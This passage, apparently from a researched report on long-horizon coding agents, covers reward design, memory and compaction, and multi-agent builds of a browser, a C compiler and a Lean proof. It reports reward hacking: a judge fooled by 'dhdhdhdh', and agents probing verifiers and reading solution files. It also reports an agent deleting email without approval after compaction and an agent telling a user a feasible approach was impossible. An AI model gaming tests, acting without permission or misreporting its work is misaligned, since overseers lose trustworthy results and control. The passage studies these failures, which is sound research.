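On all four benchmarks, SWE-MILE improved on the untrained model by at least about twice as much as GRPO did. The agent trained with SWE-MILE also needed fewer turns, 82 on SWE-bench Verified compared with 114 after GRPO, presumably because it took fewer unproductive actions. These attempts are still short. In one training run, attempts averaged 47 turns and about five and a half minutes of text generation.

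An agent rewarded for partial progress may learn to collect the reward without making progress. SWE-MILE guards against some obvious tricks. Opening the same file twice earns nothing extra, and an agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it loses as much credit as it gains. But the design needed careful tuning, because scores fell when Cui and colleagues gave the milestones too much weight. For whole repositories, they capped the reward for a single action, so an edit that makes 50 more tests pass earns no more than one that makes three more pass.

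SWE-MILE therefore also shifts the difficulty to designing the reward. That is easy for bug fixes, because the tests and the correct solution already exist. A new project has no correct solution to consult, and its tests would have to cover every stage. Milestones can also reward the wrong decision. An agent that builds its Lua interpreter around a single number type passes the version 5.1 tests sooner than one that prepares for version 5.3, and it earns credit for doing so. The final reward could still correct this, but the credit that SWE-MILE passes back to earlier actions shrinks by 10% with each step, so an action taken 50 steps before a milestone gets about 0.5% of the credit for reaching it.

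Rubrics can cover things that tests can't, such as whether a design leaves room for later changes, but the judge that applies them can be fooled. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a language model graded solutions to mathematics problems. The scores suddenly became perfect because the solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the next judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. SWE-TRACE combines its rubric scores with test results, which limits the damage a fooled judge can do, and its gains over GRPO show that judges can help. On a project of several months, though, more of the reward would have to come from the judge, because tests would capture less of what matters.

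The summaries that agents write when their context window fills up are a small example of the same trade-off. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that training on these summaries lets a model learn from attempts with hundreds of actions, much longer than its context window. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the simple approach that Cursor also uses, which is to give everything in an attempt a single final reward. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries, and adds a separate signal that evaluates each summary directly. By May 2026, Cursor's attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The announcement of Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes credit assignment as increasingly difficult and introduces written feedback on particular points in an attempt.

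Lambert recalls that researchers once thought reasoning models would need rewards for each step of a mathematical argument, but scaling up rewards for the final answer worked better. That is a precedent for expecting the simple approach to win, though he wasn't sure the same would happen when rewards become much rarer. The extra feedback clearly helped in SWE-MILE's results, but the experiment didn't test whether GRPO would catch up with more compute.

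### Learning more steadily from the same reward

Some improvements change how the model learns from the reward and leave the reward itself mostly unchanged. One is to change the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses the evidence from a batch of attempts to update the weights. The usual optimiser is Adam. A newer one, Muon, evens out each update so that a few strong patterns in the evidence don't drown out weaker ones. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Muon on bug-fixing tasks with models of 2 billion and 4 billion weights.

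Ruan and colleagues also stopped using groups of attempts. Their model attempts each task once, and the program compares the result with earlier results on the same task. With groups, seven finished attempts may have to wait for the eighth, which is a much bigger problem when attempts take days instead of minutes. The full method also corrects for attempts made by older versions of the model and adds small penalties for overlong messages and failed tool calls. In the runs they selected for comparison, it reached higher success rates than simpler versions with either optimiser, and success rates declined during several runs with Adam.

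All of these success rates come from the training tasks, so they don't show that the agents improved on new ones. The method makes training more stable and reduces waiting, and both would matter more for longer attempts. But apart from the small penalties, the model still gets a single pass or fail per attempt. A better optimiser can make better use of that feedback, but it can't identify the bad decision in a failed project if the attempts don't contain that information.

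### New abilities or sharper ones

All of these methods make some of a model's existing behaviors more frequent. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this can produce new abilities. If it can't, the judgment a model needs for long projects must come from pretraining, however much reinforcement learning follows.

Researchers mostly study the question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 increases from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, and the trained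 model solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while learning from a stronger model's solutions expanded the range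 of problems they could solve.

They studied models of up to 32 billion weights that answered in one go, and suggested that longer training or many-step interaction with an environment might give a different result. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, got a different result on some tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike those in its training, but the gains levelled off on others.

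Work from 2026 supports both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on a model with 14 billion weights in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues trained five models on mathematics problems and found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average. They then added three rounds of training on a teacher's worked solutions, resuming reinforcement learning after each. Each round used 10 problems that the model solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts and 10 that were just out of its reach even with 256. Afterward, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

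This result supports Yue and colleagues' diagnosis but makes the limit look less serious, because a few dozen examples were enough to overcome it. This approach is harder to apply at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to provide the examples. A lab would have to get them from people, or from its own model given more time and help than usual.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where a model's advantage after reinforcement learning comes from. The training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing only those tokens raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin every answer with the word "Alright",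 as the trained model did, was enough to raise its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

Reinforcement learning contributed choices that the base model wouldn't normally have made, so it may add more than this result first suggests. Making the base model stick more closely to its own preferences, which is sharpening in the narrowest sense, brought no consistent gain on these problems. A few different decisions changed the rest of the solution, and solutions with the borrowed tokens were almost twice as long as the base model's. Something similar could apply to software projects, where a handful of design decisions can determine whether months of otherwise competent work succeed.

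The experiments closest to long coding work give more support to the idea that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Motwani and colleagues tested their model on chains of six to eight problems and found that it still beat the original model when each had 128 attempts, whereas ordinary training on single problems gave no such advantage. Cursor reports that training Composer 2 on realistic software tasks raised both its average score and its best score over several attempts. This is the only one of these results from a large commercial coding agent, but Cursor doesn't give results for hundreds of attempts, where Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake the trained ones.

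*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests how these findings can all be true. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. Ordinary training on a fixed set of problems includes few at that edge, and they become rarer as the model improves, whereas a curriculum keeps adding them.

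The distinction between sharpening and creating also matters less for long projects. Suppose a project takes 1,000 decisions and a model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the finished project. If training raises the accuracy on each decision to 99.9%, that chance rises to 37%. This would count as sharpening, because the model could already make each decision correctly, but it can now finish a project that was practically impossible for it before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports a similar argument with theory and experiments. It argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps a model can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions it couldn't reach before.

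Reinforcement learning can only teach decisions that the model sometimes gets right and that some reward can pick out. Training on short tasks can make an agent extremely reliable at reading, editing and testing code. It helps less with a skill such as seeing that a design which passes every test will cause trouble two months later, and abandoning it. If the agent never does that in any of its attempts, training has nothing to reinforce. If it does so in one attempt, either that attempt has to continue long enough to earn the reward, or someone has to design a reward given for the decision when the agent makes it.

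## Can a model that does not learn on the job see a long project through?

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so after three months on a project its network is exactly the same as when it started. Patel used this to argue against short AI timelines in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

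Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become. Patel granted that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph, a model's next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him.

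Engineers working on a project learn its unwritten conventions, the reasons for old decisions, and their colleagues' preferences, which may become clear only when a colleague rejects something. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a function for setting up a document search engine. By convention, such functions in the project register their language model with a shared router, where other parts of the program look it up, but no file documents this. The agent's function ran without errors but failed every test. The agent's reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a missing requirement, so it never looked for one.

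The reason for a decision can get lost during a long project. Suppose an agent spends three months rebuilding a company's billing system. On the second day, a developer tells it not to change the rounding module. The module rounds half-cents down, which looks like a bug, but an important customer's accounting software rejects invoices that round any other way. No test covers this, because the customer's software is outside the company. In the tenth week, somebody asks the agent to tidy up the calculations, and it opens the module. It now needs the developer's remark from many context windows earlier.

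### Longer context windows

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep the whole conversation in the context window. As long as the remark about rounding is there, the agent has both the instruction and the reason for it in the developer's own words. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended this approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job, and noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words.

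Agents fill their context windows quickly. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a session in which an agent nearly filled a 176,000-token window with its investigation before writing any of the code it was meant to produce. Long contexts also use a lot of memory. Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an older open model that needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem that needs no new research.

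A model may also use a long context badly. Amodei said a model can perform worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. Zhao's small models made more mistakes in the same calculations when the prompt contained a longer list of numbers.

There is some evidence of this for coding too. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the complete records of an agent's earlier tasks in the same repository into its context. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually do, it succeeded 94.0% of the time without any history and 90.0% with records of 13 to 35 earlier tasks. The difference is only two tasks, so chance may explain some of it. The history caused losses in 0.7% of cases when the records covered only related tasks, and in 4.2% when they also included unrelated ones. Most of a real project's history is unrelated to the agent's current task.

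### Summaries of old context

Compaction is when a scaffold replaces old context with a summary or another shortened record. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats compaction as necessary for long sessions in Codex, Claude Code and similar agents. The model must write the summary before it knows what the rest of the project will require. Patel complained that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary didn't mention why they had made it.

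Warnings like the one about rounding are especially likely to disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them, but instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can recover a specification from the code it has already written, but its files may contain no record of a prohibition. If each compaction independently dropped 19% of the remaining constraints, only about 35% would remain after five compactions. The real losses are probably less regular, since a constraint kept in one summary may be more likely to be kept in the next.

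These omissions change what agents do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was told to clean up an email inbox but to ask before deleting anything. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to ask. When the user repeated that instruction straight after compaction, the share of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13%.

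A decision can disappear the same way an instruction can. Woolford and Suzuki studied an agent that had to make text copied from a terminal program come out clean. In its reasoning, the agent decided to intercept the program's own copy function. Then its context filled up. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and told the user that intercepting the copy was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

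| What the agent had to work from | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| The full history, in a larger window | 15 of 15 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shortened digest, with a search tool for older entries | 12 of 35 |
| All user messages and the agent's visible text word for word, with a helper that searches the full session | 24 of 35 |

Some agents with the full history also wondered whether the plan would work, but they could still read the earlier reasoning that had settled the question. Of the 35 summaries, 26 included the flat claim that the copy could not be intercepted, and several agents then treated this as something they had established themselves. However, the more negative summaries didn't clearly lead to worse results. A different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, lost the plan in all 20 runs with a summary and kept it in 14 of 20 with the word-for-word record, even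 though the helper couldn't search the original reasoning.

Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, and the best method in the table is their own. The case shows how an agent can lose a decision, but not how often that happens. The rounding module would be vulnerable for the same reason. An agent can see from the code that the rounding looks wrong, but not that somebody has already considered this and decided to keep the rounding.

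Developers can train agents to summarise better. *AutoCompact* (2026) lets an agent choose when to compact its context, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts on the fix, and rewards it for completing the task. But such a reward only favours keeping information that turns out to matter within the same task, so if training tasks last a few hours, the agent is not rewarded for remembering a remark for ten weeks.

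### Notes, search and helper agents

A note in a file survives every compaction. Many projects have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with commands, conventions and an outline of the architecture. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a persistent long-term memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. A good note includes the scope and limits of a rule. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) represents each rule by the behaviour it requires, the files it covers, when it applies and any exception, and keeps the evidence separately. In the billing project, "don't touch the rounding" would be too little. The note would also name the module and the customer, and include that the rule ends if the customer replaces its software.

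Somebody has to realise on the second day that the remark is worth writing down, and notes go out of date. So far, notes have done little to raise test scores. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow context files, and test and explore more thoroughly as a result, but don't solve significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no improvement in correctness in three Python repositories, although it couldn't rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Neither result is much evidence about a warning like the one in the billing project, because a benchmark whose tests don't include the customer's software would give the agent no credit for leaving the rounding alone.

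With search, nobody needs to predict what will matter, because an agent can look through the code, its documentation and its version history whenever a question comes up. In the billing project, it could find every place that uses the rounding module. It might also find an old commit message that mentions the customer, but only if somebody wrote one and the agent looks before editing.

A coding agent might fail most tasks that depend on project-specific knowledge even if it could find all the relevant code. Jiang and colleagues tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, on such tasks, and it solved 19.1% of them. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution relied on raised its success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Having the agent explore the repository and summarise what it learned about that code raised the rate by only another 4.8% in relative terms.

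The scaffold can also start a helper agent with an empty context. The helper might read thousands of lines and return a single paragraph, which leaves the main agent's context window free for the main job. Anything the helper leaves out of its report is lost when it finishes. The helper also knows only what the main agent tells it. If the main agent delegates the tidying-up without passing on the warning, the helper will probably mistake the rounding for an error and change it.

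Woolford and Suzuki's best method used a helper to search the old session, and it worked well when agents asked the right question. In six cases the helper returned the original plan, and five of those agents immediately adopted it and carried it out. But only 8 of 37 requests concerned earlier designs or decisions, and most of the rest were for exact output from earlier commands. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the text that explained what compaction had deleted and how to recover it, no agent asked about the design. Storing the reason for the odd rounding is therefore not enough, because the agent must also suspect that a reason exists.

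### Does stored experience improve later work?

Memory systems try to automate this by recording what an agent learns from each task and supplying the relevant parts later. Chen and colleagues tested five of them on real repository histories. Claude Code, running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through earlier tasks in order while the memory system recorded notes, then attempted a later task from the same repository. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, its success rate was 35.3% in fresh runs without memory and 42.6% with the best combination of system and history. The agent could mostly find the right files without memory, but memory helped it choose the right lines and make better edits.

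Memory also caused failures. On the 50 easier tasks, average success across the five systems was 94.9% with only related history and 93.3% with a longer, more mixed history, compared with 94.0% without memory. Chen and colleagues found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly shaped the bad decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after correctly identifying the files to change. An agent with an outdated note about rounding might similarly protect the module long after the customer had stopped needing it.

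Agents given the complete raw history needed about 34% fewer steps than agents with no history, and 29% to 35% fewer than agents given a memory system's notes. They searched and read less, apparently because the raw history still contained the failed attempts, revisions and test results that notes tend to leave out. But they didn't solve more tasks than agents with the best memory systems, and they had to process several times as much input.

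*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests separately whether useful experience exists and whether a memory system can deliver it. Each of its 111 tasks comes with a short lesson from earlier work in the same repository that had helped a reference model. When given this lesson directly, four of five other models improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, but each gain was small enough to be chance. When four existing memory systems had to find a lesson in the same history themselves, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model without memory.

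The systems usually found relevant history but left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript. Given one 334-line record about a different issue, a model went from four successes in four attempts to none, while a one-line record from another system did no harm. Deleting random lines from long records helped almost as much as deleting the lines that looked like misleading instructions, so length alone caused much of the damage.

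These experiments probably understate what memory could contribute to a long project. Each benchmark problem has its own description and tests, and in Chen and colleagues' setup the agent solved 73% of the original set without memory. An agent in its tenth week on a billing system would depend more on earlier work. Neither benchmark tested the leading Claude or GPT models, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant records. Still, the results count against the idea that today's memory systems already replace months of experience.

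### Whether writing things down is enough

Amodei and Patel disagree less about coding than their general positions suggest. Amodei said in the interview that complaints about coding agents are rarely about their unfamiliarity with a codebase. Patel suggested this was because a codebase is an external store of memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that, in that case, the model was getting everything it needed from its context. A new employee might take six months to understand the code, he said, while the model reads it. Patel's original essay had already treated software as a partial exception because so much of it is text.

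*When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, without a breakthrough in updating weights. Lambert, in Interconnects, likewise thought that letting a model refer to past conversations and corrections could help a lot. An agent can also keep better records than most people do. It can write down the reason for every decision as it makes it, with little effort, and read the whole file in seconds in a later session.

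Patel replies that notes can't pass on a skill. In software, however, a model gets most of its general skill from training, so unlike the saxophone students, it starts the project able to program. It mainly lacks knowledge of this project, and some of that knowledge can be written down even when reading the code won't reveal it. Jiang and colleagues had an agent practise by rewriting existing functions whose code they had removed. They compared its versions with the originals, let it correct the differences, and had it write notes on what it had misunderstood. The scaffold then showed each note automatically when the agent came to related code, so the agent didn't have to know what to ask for. The agent's success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method.

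So at least some knowledge that seems to require experience can be written down, although it took practice to get it. This method is limited because it learns from what the existing code does. In the billing project, it would teach the agent that half-cents round down, but nothing about the customer. It would also do little to help the agent learn a colleague's taste or sense which designs will cause trouble in this particular system. Those abilities are closer to what Patel means by skill, and no experiment here measures how much a long project depends on them. Methods that change a model's weights after deployment are meant to capture them.

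Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast that coding agents typically failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents, not because they lacked experience. He said they couldn't yet match a person given three hours. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LongCLI-Bench*, which tested agents on 20 programming tasks that take an expert about 17 hours on average. The best agent completed 16.7% of them, and most tasks stalled before they were 30% complete, when the agents still had little to forget. A plan written by a person helped the agents much more than self-correction did.

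Agents have since improved enough to finish tasks that take people about a working week, even though their weights stay fixed. Fixed weights therefore don't confine agents to short jobs. Their success is weaker evidence about projects of several months, because the people METR times are also new to the code when they start each task. In the tenth week of the billing project, the agent would be competing with an engineer who was there when the developer explained the rounding.

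## What have agents built in runs of days or weeks?

Since January 2026, Cursor and Anthropic have reported projects in which agents worked for days or weeks with little supervision. The results include a web browser, a C compiler and a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Teams of agents did the work, and in the software projects no single session lasted the whole run. Each new session started with an empty context and continued from the files earlier sessions had left.

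### A browser and a compiler

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents at Cursor spent close to a week building a browser from scratch. (The title of Willison's later interview with Lin refers to thousands.) The agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, but Lin doesn't give the price. Willison (2026, republished by Conffab, 2026) tried the browser. Google's homepage looked mostly correct, but its buttons weren't styled correctly, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the browser's tab showed a garbled name. Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build a whole browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now thought he might have been off by three years.

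Cursor also used agents to move its own product's codebase from one interface framework to another. This took more than three weeks, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new version passed Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful review when Lin wrote about it. On a smaller job, one long-running agent rewrote the video rendering for an upcoming product, making it 25 times as fast, and Cursor merged that code.

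*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives a fuller account of a project at Anthropic in early 2026. Carlini had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no internet access and no code to start from. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in fees. The compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database Postgres, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

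The work took nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents ran day and night, an average session lasted less than three hours.

The compiler also had serious faults. To start Linux on x86 processors, some code must run in an old 16-bit mode and fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for that part, so it calls GCC, an established C compiler, instead. Their assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The compiler also produced less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to get several of these problems fixed, with only partial success, because new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. He judged that the project had nearly reached the model's limits. But those limits had moved quickly, since the previous model, Opus 4.5, had written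 a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that build on a lot of earlier mathematics. To formalise such a proof, people have to rewrite it in a language like Lean, spelling out every step so that a program can check it, and do the same for any earlier results that nobody has formalised yet. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to formalise a proof of the theorem in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

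In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they ran an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them with occasional remarks about priorities, such as asking them to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other project.

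Anthropic doesn't say how much the proof cost. The compiler cost about $143 per million tokens its agents wrote. At that rate, the six billion tokens written for the proof would cost roughly $860,000, although the models and their prices differ. Buzzard's own project has a grant of £1 million over five years.

Buzzard compiled the proof, checked it with a separate tool and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it holds. He added that it tells mathematicians essentially nothing new, because it faithfully follows the early literature, but he was excited that agents could formalise thousands of pages of that literature in 11 days. On a machine with 96 processor cores, the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and it is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026)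 used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers it draws on. Asher found no mathematical error, but some of the intermediate results cover only the special cases that this proof needs, which makes them harder to reuse.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with a much larger team of agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

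| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional remarks about priorities | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left |
| Extra starting material | The goal in one line of Lean | The goal, 59 milestones on the way to it, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run |

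The second team needed no researcher to steer it, but it started with much more, including its milestones. Choosing milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so the second run shows more about carrying out a plan than making one.

Smaller proofs need far fewer resources. Anthropic also reports that agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

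### How a team of agents works together

Adding agents can make results worse. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks. Agents were about 30% less successful on average when they cooperated on two tasks than when one agent did both. They communicated poorly, departed from what they had agreed and misjudged what their partners were doing.

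Cursor had similar problems. Its agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the locks made the system more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project. Cursor solved most of this by giving the agents different roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and workers complete the tasks without dealing with the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the others.

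Carlini's team of agents had no leader. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, the version control system Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim, and then a new session began.

This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents had to compile Linux, which is one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. To solve this, Carlini had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the agent could hand some of those files back to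 GCC to narrow down the fault. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files. A person had to find this way of dividing the job, and the method depended on having a compiler that already worked.

The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated each other's work. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University developed. It keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, then prove one or split it further. Each statement and proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one.

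The second run replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where an automatic grader checked them. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them.

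Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He watched for mistakes that the existing tests missed and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. He kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows. Because the agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests, he added a quick mode that runs only 1% or 10% of them.

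Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't detect beforehand that the statement being proved is false. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. Agents also reviewed each other's plans. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the proposed proof relied on a theorem expected to take months. Another agent dropped its planned proof after a second agent showed that one of the proof's assumptions was false. Such reviews can catch some early planning mistakes that no test exposes.

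### Lower scores on benchmarks

Agents did much worse on the 20 long projects in SWE-Marathon. One task is to write a C compiler in Rust, and the verifier compares the compiler with GCC on 896 tests. Another is to translate Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, from one programming language to another, and it has about 3,600 tests. A third is to clone the messaging service Slack, and an AI agent also uses the finished product to judge its interface. Some tasks also set a minimum speed. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each combination tried every task five times, and none passed more than 30% of its attempts.

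An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest were accumulated context that the scaffolds sent again with every call. Attempts that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked attempts at each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Some agents got stuck in loops, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code attempts with the least of this kind of repetition passed 41.9% of the time, while those with the most passed 3.2%. Repetition may be a symptom of being stuck as much as a cause of failure.

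Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures from about half of the tasks. The agent submitted code that didn't work in 42% of the failures and ran out of time in 31%. In all but two failures, GPT-5.5 also found signs that the agent had not checked its work properly. Better testing before submission could plausibly have exposed the fault.

Agents also appeared to try to exploit the tests in 13.8% of attempts, for example by probing the verifier or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a clear way around the verifier. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these, so none earned a pass. The rate ranged from 26% of attempts with GPT-5.5 to 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are minimums, because the audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace. SWE-Marathon's designers had used an adversarial agent to search for loopholes beforehand, which few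 ordinary projects would do. Carlini describes the compiler's call to GCC for 16-bit code as cheating, although the workaround is visible to anyone who reads the code.

Scores were also low on LongCLI-Bench, from February 2026, partly because Feng and colleagues excluded tasks that OpenAI's Codex could already do. They chose the benchmark's 20 tasks from about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows. They tested three versions of GPT-5 Codex, three Claude models and three open models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did best, each completing 16.7% of the tasks. The share of attempts that ended less than 30% complete ranged from 38% for Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The Codex and Claude agents typically worked for 9 to 18 minutes on tasks that take an expert about 17 hours.

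Feng and colleagues then gave two of the agents different kinds of help. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each completed.

| Help given | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Test results from the previous round, over three rounds | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| A plan written by a person, without code | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Up to three answers from a person during the work | 45.0 | 58.3 |
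| Both the plan and the answers | 50.0 | 61.7 |

Opus 4.6's success rate more than tripled when it used test results to correct its work, so their figures don't support calling the gains from self-correction marginal. Giving it a human plan instead raised the rate by less than another 5 percentage points. Each task took 15 minutes with the plan, compared with 44 for the three rounds of self-correction.

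The models tested on both benchmarks are now out of date, and newer models would probably score higher. But the tested models' age can't explain all of the difficulty, because the newer Claude Opus 5.5 completed fewer than one in five of Zeng and colleagues' chains of requests.

### Why the results differ

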